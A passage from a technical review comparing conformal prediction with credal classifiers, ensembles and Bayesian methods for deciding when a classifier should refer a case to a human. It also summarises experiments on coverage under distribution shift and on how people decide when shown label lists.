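Barber and colleagues gave a bound in 2023 that holds even when the shift is unknown. In the version in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the score distributions of held-out and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. A 90% guarantee therefore drops to 85% at a distance of 0.05 and to 40% at a distance of 0.5. Small shifts can reduce coverage only slightly, but the clinic cannot calculate the distance without diagnoses for some of the new cases.

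Recent work mostly follows one of three approaches, the first of which is to protect against every shift up to a stated size. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every case to change slightly and a small share of cases to change arbitrarily. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the resulting rule for the cut-off. For 99 held-out cases, if every score may shift by up to 0.02 and 5% of cases may change arbitrarily, the clinic would take roughly the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th and add 0.02. If that share is 10%, the rule gives no finite cut-off for a 10% error rate, and every label stays on every list. The designer has to choose both numbers without having seen future cases, much as a user of the imprecise Dirichlet model has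 to choose s.

A second approach uses new cases that have no diagnoses yet. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, label these cases with the classifier and compute the cut-off from those labels. They prove a lower bound on coverage when the shift within each class is limited. In experiments with digits and small photographs, the method reduced the loss of coverage but returned longer lists.

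The third option, obtaining some new diagnoses, needs the fewest assumptions. If the held-out cases come from the new population, they are exchangeable with future cases, so the average guarantee holds again even if the classifier is out of date. Zhou and colleagues use some of the new labels to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old classifier will be right, and the rest to calibrate lists that take this prediction into account.

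Zhou and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from the WILDS benchmark. They trained the classifier on one hospital's images, then drew a tenth of the new images from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 newly labelled images, every method they compared reached 90% coverage on average. Standard conformal lists fell well short of that on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited lists did better on those images without being much longer on average. They acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train from very few labels. The method also needs labels from the new population, so it cannot protect the first patients after an unexpected change.

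Distribution shift can void the conformal guarantee, but most credal classifiers have no such guarantee even without shift, so this alone does not make them safer. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) note that older methods, including the naive credal classifier, lack the guarantee. Most credal sets also barely widened in the corrupted-image experiments.

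### Conformal lists as credal answers

The two methods also have a formal connection. Instead of applying a single cut-off, a conformal program can give each label a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as high as that label's own:

(1 + number of held-out scores at least as high)/(n + 1).

For the rash with probabilities of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15, suppose 24 of the 99 held-out scores are at least as high as eczema's, 14 as psoriasis's and 3 as ringworm's. The p-values are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.04. The list for a 10% error rate again contains eczema and psoriasis, the two labels with p-values above 0.1.

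To get a credal set, the program raises the largest p-value to 1 and treats the p-values as upper probabilities. The upper probability of a group of labels is the largest p-value in the group. For the rash, the upper probability is 0.15 for psoriasis, 0.04 for ringworm, and 0.15 for "psoriasis or ringworm". The lower probability is therefore 0.85 for eczema and 0.96 for "eczema or psoriasis".

An imprecise highest density region is the smallest set of labels whose lower probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 90%, eczema alone is not enough, because its lower probability is 0.85. Eczema and psoriasis together reach the level, so the region matches the conformal list. *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proves that the two always match in the original version of conformal prediction, which has no separate held-out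 set. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the split version.

The match doesn't give ordinary credal classifiers a coverage guarantee, because it holds only for a credal set built from conformal p-values. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* explains that the usual guarantee for a credal classifier's label set is weaker than the conformal one. It applies only to distributions in the credal set, while the conformal guarantee applies to every exchangeable distribution. If three networks are all wrong, a label set to which each gives at least 90% probability may contain the true label much less than 90% of the time. The proof by Caprio and colleagues also assumes exchangeability, so it does not cover distribution shift.

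The credal set from p-values also has a different meaning from the earlier ones. It places eczema's probability between 0.85 and 1, although the program gave eczema 0.48. If 0.48 is right for this rash, the true distribution lies outside the set. The list of labels here depends as much on the rule that chooses it as on the credal set. Under the dominance rule, the same set would give "eczema" alone, because dominance returns a second label only when the second-largest p-value is at least 0.5.

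Caprio and colleagues find it puzzling that conformal prediction returns informative sets of labels, because it resembles inference from a completely vacuous prior, which by Walley's result should stay uninformative whatever the data. They conjecture that conformal prediction avoids this result because it satisfies only a weaker form of coherence. Another reason may be that the conformal guarantee concerns an error rate over many cases, while inference from a vacuous prior has to produce a belief about each one.

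### Ranking cases by more than list length

A system that defers needs to identify the most doubtful cases, and list length is a crude guide. Suppose the adjusted p-values are 1, 0.15 and 0.04 for the first rash and 1, 0.95 and 0.04 for a second. Both rashes get a list of two labels, but psoriasis is a much more plausible alternative to eczema for the second rash.

Chau and colleagues therefore score the whole credal set. One of their scores is the generalised Hartley measure, which is normally impossible to compute for a hundred labels. For a credal set built from conformal p-values, the formula shrinks to one term per label. With the p-values in descending order a1, a2, ..., ak and a final a(k+1) = 0, it is

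(a1 − a2) log2 1 + (a2 − a3) log2 2 + ... + (ak − a(k+1)) log2 k.

This is the average logarithm of the list's length over all possible error rates. The first rash scores 0.17 and the second 0.97.

For selective prediction, Chau and colleagues used four image collections with about a hundred labels or more. They computed p-values from 5,000 held-out images (2,677 for Caltech-101) and ranked another 1,000 by uncertainty. They then measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for rejection rates from 0% to 90%, averaged over ten random splits. For shift detection, they took a network trained on CIFAR-10, computed p-values from 5,000 clean images, and measured the AUROC for distinguishing clean images from shifted ones. The table compares the Hartley score with the classifier's top probability and with list length at the best of three error rates (1%, 5% and 10%). All figures are percentages.

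| Test | Images | Hartley score | List length | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Rejection | Caltech-101 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Rejection | Tiny ImageNet | 85.1 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Rejection | ImageNetV2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Shift | CIFAR-100 | 86.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Shift | CIFAR-10.1 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Shift | Fashion-MNIST | 95.7 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
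| Shift | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 68.6 |

The Hartley score beat list length in every row. How well list length detected shift depended heavily on the chosen error rate. At 10%, its AUROC was exactly 50% on all four shift tests, no better than chance. The classifier was probably so accurate on clean images that the cut-off fell below 0.5, where at most one label can pass. Chau and colleagues fill empty lists with the top label, so every list would then have had exactly one label.

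The advantage over the top probability is much smaller. On Caltech-101, the classifier's second-highest probability, which is a simpler score, reached 97.7%, almost the same as the Hartley score. The result also depends on how the program computes its conformal scores. The table uses 1 minus the label's probability, as in the clinic's example. When Chau and colleagues tried three alternatives, the top probability beat all of their credal scores on every selective prediction test.

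These gains do not come from new evidence about the input. With the conformal score in the table, the p-values are the classifier's own probabilities on a different scale, except that the largest is raised to 1. The familiar and unfamiliar marks, both at 50%, would therefore get the same credal set and Hartley score, as they did with decalibration. Chau and colleagues accordingly describe their scores as measures of total uncertainty and do not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They also note that raising the largest p-value removes the warning that an empty list would give, and suggest reporting the original value separately.

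### Calibrating the credal set itself

Conformal prediction can also guarantee distribution coverage. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier do this with held-out cases that many people have labelled, so each case has a distribution over labels instead of a single label. The score of a case is the distance between its distribution and the one the classifier predicts. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest distance becomes a radius, and the credal set for a new input contains every distribution within that radius of the prediction. If the cases are exchangeable, the credal set contains the true distribution at least 90% of the time.

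Many credal sets from deep networks would benefit from such a check, but few data sets have the labels it requires. The radius is also the same for every input, so the set does not grow when a photograph is unfamiliar. Javanmardi and colleagues offer a second version in which a network also predicts how far the true distribution is likely to be from the predicted one, so the sets can differ in size.

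The 2025 paper by Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues goes a step further and turns credal sets into lists. For each input, the method looks for the shortest list that contains the true label with at least 90% probability under every distribution in the credal set. It can include a label at random with a chosen probability, which makes the search a linear program. For the rash on which two models gave (0.62, 0.10, 0.28) and (0.10, 0.62, 0.28), it would always list eczema and psoriasis and add ringworm 64% of the time. The list then contains the true label with a probability of exactly 0.9 under both models. A clinic might prefer to always include ringworm, because otherwise two doctors with the same photograph could receive different lists.

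If the credal set contains the true distribution, this method achieves 90% coverage for each individual case, which conformal prediction alone cannot do. In practice nobody knows whether the set contains it. With credal sets from an ensemble, the lists met the 90% target for 52% of CIFAR-10 images, 61% of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI and 33% of the scans in QualityMRI. When Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated the method with held-out distributions, these shares rose to between 90% and 94%. But the calibrated lists for the scans averaged 1.93 of the two possible labels, so a radiologist would have learned almost nothing from them.

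### Credal and conformal lists on the same images

The same paper makes a rare direct comparison of the two approaches. Javanmardi and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept the 12 whose predictions lay closest to the average. The credal method used all 12 predictions. The conformal method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), used only their average and added labels in order of probability until their total probability reached a threshold. The researchers calibrated both methods to 90% label coverage on clean images, then tested them on increasingly noisy images.

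| Images | Credal coverage | Credal list length | APS coverage | APS list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 1.09 | 90% | 1.01 |
| Noise, level 1 | 87% | 1.62 | 84% | 1.31 |
| Noise, level 3 | 60% | 2.08 | 51% | 1.56 |
| Noise, level 5 | 48% | 2.10 | 38% | 1.53 |

Both methods failed badly under heavy noise. The credal lists contained the true label more often, but they were longer, and any method can raise its coverage by adding labels. The paper's other calibrations of APS allow a rough comparison at equal length. At level 5, APS lists averaging 1.79 labels covered 43% of images, and those averaging 3.30 labels covered 64%. A straight line between these points gives about 47% at 2.10 labels, the average length of the credal lists. This is almost the same as the credal method's 48%. At level 3, the same calculation gives 60% for APS, which equals the credal method's coverage.

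The credal sets do not seem to have picked better labels, but they usefully made the lists grow more when the images became noisy, even though the program was not told about the noise. They brought no benefit on clean images, where the lists were slightly longer than those of APS and met the 90% target for individual images less often (34% against 56%, with large variation between runs).

In a small artificial example from the same paper, Javanmardi and colleagues trained an ensemble on points along a line, leaving gaps with no data. The credal lists grew longer in the gaps, as one would hope, while APS lists based on the average prediction did not do so consistently.

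Published comparisons between conformal lists and lists chosen by dominance or E-admissibility are hard to find. A fair comparison would give both methods the same trained networks and the same held-out labels, which the credal method could use to choose s or α. It would match the methods' average list lengths on familiar data, then test both on shifted data without further adjustment. It should also compare credal methods such as CreWare with a conformal method whose scores account for distance from the training data.

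For a system that defers, comparing the methods at the same number of reviews may be more useful than comparing them at the same list length. If each method sent 100 of 1,000 marks to a doctor, the clinic could count the wrong diagnoses among the 900 that the program handled alone.

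## Comparison with Bayesian methods and ensembles

A clinic with several trained networks can decide which cases to refer without using a credal set. It can average the networks' probabilities and send a case to a doctor when the average is too uncertain or the networks disagree too much. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles usually defer in this way, so a credal classifier has to improve on this method to justify the extra step of forming a credal set.

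### Averages and disagreement

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a Bayesian neural network large enough to be useful, so programs draw perhaps 100 settings of the weights from an approximation to the posterior and average their predictions. A deep ensemble also averages the predictions of its networks. Each weight setting or network is called a member.

The simplest rule for deferring is Chow's, applied to the average. With the clinic's costs, the program answers if the top averaged probability is above 0.9. Another rule defers when the members disagree, which researchers usually measure by mutual information:

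entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

Mutual information is 0 when all members give the same probabilities. Here are two pairs of members with the same average:

| Members' probabilities of "malignant" | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.1 to 0.9 |
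| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 only |

The credal set and the mutual information show the contradiction in the first pair, but the average does not. An ensemble that reports both the average and the mutual information can therefore distinguish the two cases without a credal set. Chow's rule refers both cases to a doctor, and the dominance rule returns both labels in each case.

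The entropy gap of the first pair is also 0.53 bits. For the same members, the gap is never smaller than the mutual information, because the credal set contains the average prediction and the set's lowest entropy can't exceed the members' average entropy. The two measures differ most when one member disagrees with all the others. Suppose nine members give "malignant" a probability of 0.97 and the tenth gives it 0.4. The mutual information is 0.15 bits, but the entropy gap is 0.81 bits. The average probability is 0.913, so Chow's rule returns "malignant", while dominance returns both labels.

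Mutual information can also be low when members favour different labels. In a binary problem, if two members give the same label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss this criticism and describe alternatives that average a distance measure over all pairs of members.

### What the credal step adds to the same networks

Several credal methods start from an ordinary ensemble's predictions, so any improvement over that ensemble must come from how they use those predictions. CreDRO also changes the training, by preparing each ensemble member for a different amount of distribution shift. Wang and colleagues therefore included a control ensemble trained the same way but scored by mutual information, without credal sets.

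They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each method's uncertainty score separated CIFAR-10 test images from those of five other datasets. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for ensembles of twenty networks, averaged over three runs.

| Training and score | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mutual information | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
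| Ordinary, entropy gap (credal wrapper) | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| CreDRO training, mutual information | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| CreDRO training, entropy gap | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

On average, the new training added 1.0 percentage points and the credal output added another 1.5. With five ensemble members, the gains were 1.4 and 1.3 points. The credal output therefore accounts for roughly half of CreDRO's advantage over an ordinary ensemble.

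Some of that half depends on how the program builds a set from the members' predictions. CreDRO uses the box rather than the smaller set of weighted averages. With five members, the entropy gap computed over the weighted averages beat mutual information by 0.7 points, and using the box added another 0.6. With twenty members, the box added only 0.3.

The control separates training from output, but it doesn't show that the gain requires a credal set. Replacing mutual information with a different measure of disagreement might have worked as well. In their *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that the choice of measure can make a difference of much more than 1.5 points. For one ordinary ensemble separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 90.1% with mutual information but 79.9% with a similar score that is zero whenever all members agree on the top label. Comparing the entropy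 gap with the pairwise measures, using the same members, would be more informative.

CreDRO's average prediction was right on 96.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.7% for the ordinary ensemble. The gain comes entirely from training, because the credal step doesn't change the average.

Wang and colleagues also tested rejection on Camelyon17. They trained the programs on tissue images from three medical centres and tested them on about 256,000 images from two others. The test centres used different makes of scanner. As the programs rejected their most uncertain cases, CreDRO did better than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. This experiment is the closest to deferral, but it left out the control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the credal output.

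### Rejection in a larger benchmark

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, from November 2026, isolates the effect of the credal step on rejection. Its credal wrapper reuses the ten trained networks of its deep ensemble, so the two methods differ only in what they do with the predictions. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because some of its authors also developed the relative-likelihood and decalibration methods.

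The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the AUROC for detecting foreign images, both in percent and averaged over three runs. "Near" collections resemble the training images more than "far" ones do.

| Method | ImageNet: rejection | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: rejection | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
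| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Credal ensembling | 93.1 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 95.1 |
| Bayesian network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Credal Bayesian | 93.4 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 89.8 |

The credal wrapper was better than the ensemble at detecting foreign images, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. It was no better at rejection on CIFAR-10 and half a point worse on ImageNet. Credal ensembling answers with the ordinary average, so its slightly lower result on ImageNet probably comes from the order in which it rejects cases. It ranks them by the highest entropy in the credal set, which a single unusual member can raise even when the average is reliable.

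The credal Bayesian method did better than a single Bayesian network throughout, but it trains ten of them. A deep ensemble of ten networks is a fairer comparison, and it was slightly better than the credal method at rejection on both data sets.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that how the ensemble is built matters more for rejection than how a program represents uncertainty. That seems right for familiar images. If a doctor is equally good at resolving every referred case, the program should refer the cases it is most likely to get wrong, whether the difficulty comes from randomness or lack of knowledge. When the ensemble's average prediction is close to the true probability, it already ranks cases that way. The credal set is more useful when the average is misleading, as it may be for an unfamiliar image.

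### Putting a price on imprecision

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* proposes one score for Bayesian, ensemble, evidential and credal classifiers. It converts every prediction to a credal set and adds two penalties:

−ln(upper probability of the true label) + λ × imprecision.

Lower scores are better. The imprecision is 0 for a single distribution and ln k for a vacuous set over k labels. The user chooses λ, the weight on precision. The paper recommends a low λ for systems that may abstain, such as one that looks for crop diseases in drone photographs, and a high λ for systems that must always decide, such as a self-driving car.

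For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the upper probability is 0.9 for both labels, so the first penalty is 0.11 whichever label is true, and the imprecision is 0.55. For two members at 0.5, the first penalty is 0.69 and the imprecision is 0. At λ = 0.1, the contradictory pair scores 0.16 and the agreeing pair 0.69, but at λ = 1 the scores are nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.69. The contradictory pair does well at a low λ because the first penalty uses only the member that turns out to be right, although nobody could have known in advance which one that was.

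The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The ensemble had 15 members. The random-set network assigns belief to groups of labels as well as to single labels.

| Classifier | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, as a set | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.415 |
| Credal interval network | 0.117 | 0.356 | 0.654 |
| Evidential network | 0.229 | 1.136 | 2.270 |
| Bayesian network, as a set | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.409 |
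| Random-set network | 0.399 | 0.403 | 0.407 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |

Among the credal sets, the deep ensemble ranks first at every tested λ up to 0.9, and the random-set network narrowly overtakes it at 1. The credal interval network falls from second place to fourth as λ rises. The paper's ranking by λ leaves out averaged predictions, which have no imprecision, so their scores don't change with λ. If they are included, the averaged ensemble beats its credal set once λ exceeds about 0.43. The corresponding thresholds are 0.33 for CIFAR-100 and 0.27 for MNIST.

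A low λ can also reward a classifier for returning nearly vacuous sets. The evidential network was right on only 59% of images, and its sets had an average imprecision of 2.267 out of a possible 2.303. At λ = 0.1 it still ranked above the Bayesian network, which was right on 89%. A program that returned a vacuous set for every image would score 0.230 and also beat the Bayesian network. A clinic choosing a system that may abstain would therefore need to check how many cases each system refers, which this score does not measure.

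### Several priors over models

The choice between an average and a set also arises with small tabular datasets. Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate model by its posterior probability, which requires a prior over the models, usually a uniform one. Credal model averaging instead uses a set of priors over naive Bayes models and returns several labels when the most probable label depends on which prior in the set is used.

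Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa, in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers* (2012), applied the idea to a stronger group of models. AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators) builds one model per feature, in which all the other features may depend on that feature as well as on the label. COMP-AODE weights these models by how much better they predict the training labels than a model that ignores the features. It uses a uniform prior over the models, while COMP-AODE* uses the set of all priors that give each model a probability of at least 0.01. This minimum keeps the answers from being vacuous.

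COMP-AODE* was tested on 40 data sets with between 57 and 12,960 cases each. On average, it returned a single label for 99% of cases. COMP-AODE was right on about 82% of these, but on only 47% of the cases where the answer depended on the prior. In those prior-dependent cases, COMP-AODE* typically returned two labels, and its sets contained the true label 95% of the time.

The high determinacy follows from the way COMP-AODE computes its weights. For a model with log-likelihood L and prior probability p, the weight before rescaling is

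1 − (L + ln p)/(L0 + ln 0.01),

where L0 is the log-likelihood of the model that ignores the features. Suppose there are 500 cases, evenly split between two labels, so that L0 is about −347, and a model has L = −150. Raising its prior from 0.01 to 0.9 changes its weight only from 0.560 to 0.573. In ordinary Bayesian model averaging, the same change would multiply the model's weight by 90 before rescaling.

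The flagged cases are much harder than the rest, but rare. If the averages hold roughly, 10,000 cases would include 100 flagged ones with 53 errors, and the others would contain about 1,780 errors, so the set of priors would flag about 3% of all errors. Corani and colleagues did not test whether a threshold on COMP-AODE's top probability would flag the same cases.

On the u65 score, COMP-AODE* did significantly better than two older credal classifiers, credal model averaging and the naive credal classifier. On u80 the differences were not significant, because the older methods return sets of several labels more often and u80 gives more credit for such sets than u65 does.

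### The case for a single prior

A Bayesian can object that a good prior with a reject rule makes credal classification unnecessary. If the posterior is right, Chow's rule has the lowest expected loss, so a rule that refers different cases can only do worse on average. Suppose nine ensemble members assign a label probability 0.97 and one assigns it 0.4. The average is 0.913, and answering has an expected loss of 0.87, compared with 1 for a review. A credal program that compares the lower probability of 0.4 with the threshold refers the case, which on this view wastes a little of the doctor's time.

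From the credal viewpoint, the calculation depends on a weight that nobody has justified. The odd member counts for a tenth of the average only because the ensemble has ten members. If its weight were above about 0.123, the average would fall below 0.9 and Chow's rule would refer the case too. Gillis and Trappenberg note that researchers have rarely examined the priors used for network weights, and that approximations to the posterior that take little computation often differ substantially from the best available reference. With so little support for the ensemble members' exact weights, it is reasonable to ask whether changing them would change the decision.

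Allowing every possible weighting is very cautious, however, because one badly trained member can add a wrong label to the output, and this becomes more likely as the ensemble grows. Suppose that each member has an independent 2% chance of favouring the wrong label for an easy photograph. Dominance would then return both labels for about 10% of such photographs with five members, 33% with twenty and 87% with a hundred, although the members' average prediction would hardly change.

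A designer can discard the ensemble members furthest from the centre, as Nguyen did with random forests, or limit how far the weights may differ from equal. If the outlying member may have a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability of "malignant" ranges from 0.856 to 0.942. The program would still return "malignant" under dominance, but a rule that requires a lower probability of at least 0.9 would refer the case. The limits are themselves a prior choice, but the designer can vary them to see which decisions change.

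Wider sets also cause fewer problems when a program only ranks cases. CreDRO's entropy gaps grew as it gained members, but its ranking improved. At a threshold that flagged 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 29.8% with five members to 27.6% with twenty. A clinic that refers a fixed number of cases could therefore tolerate the larger gaps, but one that uses dominance or a fixed threshold would have to account for them.

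### When the members stop disagreeing

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as models grow. The effect appeared in ensembles of ensembles and in wider versions of networks ranging from simple ones to modern image models. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller networks inside it.

An average varies less than the individual values in it. Suppose small networks' estimates of the probability that an unfamiliar mark is malignant have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten such estimates would typically range from about 0.4 to nearly 1, so a credal classifier would return both labels. If each large network acts like an average of 16 independent small ones, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and estimates from ten large networks would typically range from about 0.62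 to 0.78. The classifier would then return only "malignant", and mutual information would fall too, even though the clinic has no more evidence about the mark.

Chow's rule would still refer this case, because the average is still 0.7. A loss of disagreement among ensemble members harms credal sets and mutual information more directly than a threshold on the average. Hofman and colleagues' benchmark includes an extreme example with a different cause, an ensemble whose ten members shared everything except the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's mutual information detected images from outside the dataset no better than chance, with AUROCs of 50.2% and 49.8%. The ensemble's area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which depends on the average, was 99.4%, compared with 99.3% for a single network.

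Kirsch also developed ways to split a large network into varied smaller ones, which recovered some of the lost uncertainty. A clinic that moves to larger networks without using such a method should recheck its referral rate and errors, because its old disagreement threshold could miss cases it used to catch.

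## How people decide when they are shown several labels

A clinic that refers a case to a doctor has to decide what to show the doctor. It could show the photograph alone, or add the program's most probable label, a list of the labels the program hasn't ruled out, or that list with a probability interval for each label. The value of a referral depends on the doctor's accuracy, which may depend on what the doctor is shown.

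Most of the controlled experiments on this question date from 2023 and 2024. Nearly all used label lists produced by conformal prediction, and most recruited members of the public instead of experts.

### Lists compared with no help

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online for three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels. For each task, 50 people got no suggestions, 50 saw a model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal list of varying length. The two kinds of list contained the true label about equally often, and people could always choose a label that wasn't listed.

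The table gives the gains in accuracy as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. A value of about 0.5 counts as a medium effect. All the gains except the gain of 0.3 were statistically significant.

| Task | Average conformal list | Three labels vs no help | Conformal list vs no help | Conformal list vs three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
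| Objects | 1.68 labels | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 labels | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 labels | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A list that always has three labels does not show how hard a case is, so its advantage over no help must come from narrowing the search. The extra gain from conformal lists is harder to explain, because their length may have helped people recognize difficult cases, but they were also shorter on average.

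A follow-up with 50 more people suggests that much of the gain in accuracy comes from the lists being shorter. For the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but a version of the method that produced longer lists, averaging 2.77 labels. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, not far above the 55.4% that people reached with three labels. People did about equally well with both versions at any given list length, but the longer version produced fewer lists with only one label, where people did best.

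The results are less encouraging for deferral because single-label lists helped most. A system that refers only indeterminate cases answers the single-label ones itself, so its reviewers never see those lists. Cresswell and colleagues found that longer lists also tended to help, but by less. They did not include a group that always saw one label, so we can't tell from the experiment whether conformal lists help more than an ordinary prediction.

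A person with a list can also be less accurate than the model alone. The model's top label was right for 67.2% of the emotion comments, while people with conformal lists were right for 59.1%. People with lists were also less accurate than the model on names, and were more accurate only on objects.

List length predicted difficulty for people, since those who worked alone were slower and less accurate on the cases with longer conformal lists. Whether people used length as a signal is less clear. With conformal lists, they chose a listed label in 92% to 99% of cases, within about one percentage point of the coverage rate shown on their screens. With three-label lists, they chose a listed label slightly more often than the coverage rate shown. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying length helps people judge when to trust a list, but the differences are two percentage points at most. Conformal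 lists saved a significant amount of time only on the names task.

### Unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. A quarter of the participants had no other help. The rest saw either the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal list. The one-label and ten-label displays included the model's probabilities, but the conformal lists did not. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had severe artificial blur, snow or frost.

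Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal list. Accuracy differed widely between kinds of image. For familiar photographs that the model found hard, people were right 74% of the time with conformal lists of about eight labels, 65% with ten labels and 56% with one, although the margins of error overlapped. When the conformal lists averaged about 52 labels, people using them were right only 53% of the time. When people with conformal lists answered wrongly on hard familiar photographs, the list contained the true label in 60% of cases.

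For corrupted photographs that the model still recognised easily, the single label worked best, at 90%, compared with 86% for ten labels and 80% for conformal lists. All three displays always included the true label, so the extra labels could only distract people.

The table covers the corrupted photographs that were hard for the model. It shows people's accuracy and, in brackets, how often the display contained the true label.

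| Average conformal list | No help | One label | Ten labels | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

In the second row, people shown ten labels, usually without the correct one among them, scored 22 percentage points lower than people with no help. People shown a single label scored only 11 points lower, even though that label was wrong more often than the list was. People may distrust one odd suggestion but assume that ten cover the possibilities. Consistent with this, 60% of the one-label group reported using the search tool's map of related labels to find a better match, compared with about a quarter of those with lists.

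The conformal lists helped a great deal in the first row and not at all in the second, where people without help were already right about half the time. Each row covers only ten photographs, so the particular images may explain some of this difference. Participants offered to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 for each of the three displays, so their valuations are a poor guide to which one to use.

These conformal lists kept the true label on hard images by growing very long. Other lists may omit it, as the short credal lists did for about half of the noisiest CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues did not test conformal lists that omitted the true label so often. Their ten-label results suggest that such lists could make a reviewer do worse than with the photograph alone, especially since 48% of the people given conformal lists chose only listed labels for corrupted images.

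### Confining people to the list

A designer can go further and forbid answers outside the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one, in which an "Other" option let participants choose from the remaining labels. In the experiment, 2,751 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers in total.

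The strict version gave higher accuracy across all the list settings that worked well. People on their own labelled 76.0% of the images correctly, while the classifier's top label was right for 84.8%, so a participant who rejected the list was often overruling a more accurate classifier.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts under the lenient version. People gave fewer correct answers when the list omitted the true label than wrong answers when the list contained it. The second count appears to include people who picked a wrong label from the list, which the strict version would not prevent, so it probably overstates the harm of free choice. The direct comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem.

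Showing a doctor a list of possible diagnoses can raise average accuracy but still lead to wrong diagnoses for some patients whom the doctor alone would have diagnosed correctly. Suppose a dermatologist correctly diagnoses 760 of 1,000 rashes when working alone and 836 when choosing from a program's lists. The lists omit the true condition for 50 of the rashes. If the dermatologist would have recognised 25 of those 50 alone, then 25 patients receive a wrong diagnosis because the lists left out the right one.

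Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how to limit it. They assume that shortening a list never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one, as long as the true label stays on it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the truth. The clinic can count such cases before it uses the program, from diagnosed cases that doctors have already judged without help. If h of n cases would have been harmed, the expected rate of harm in future cases stays within a chosen limit when

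(h + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, the clinic can accept list settings that would have harmed at most four patients. This guarantee has the same limitations as conformal prediction's.

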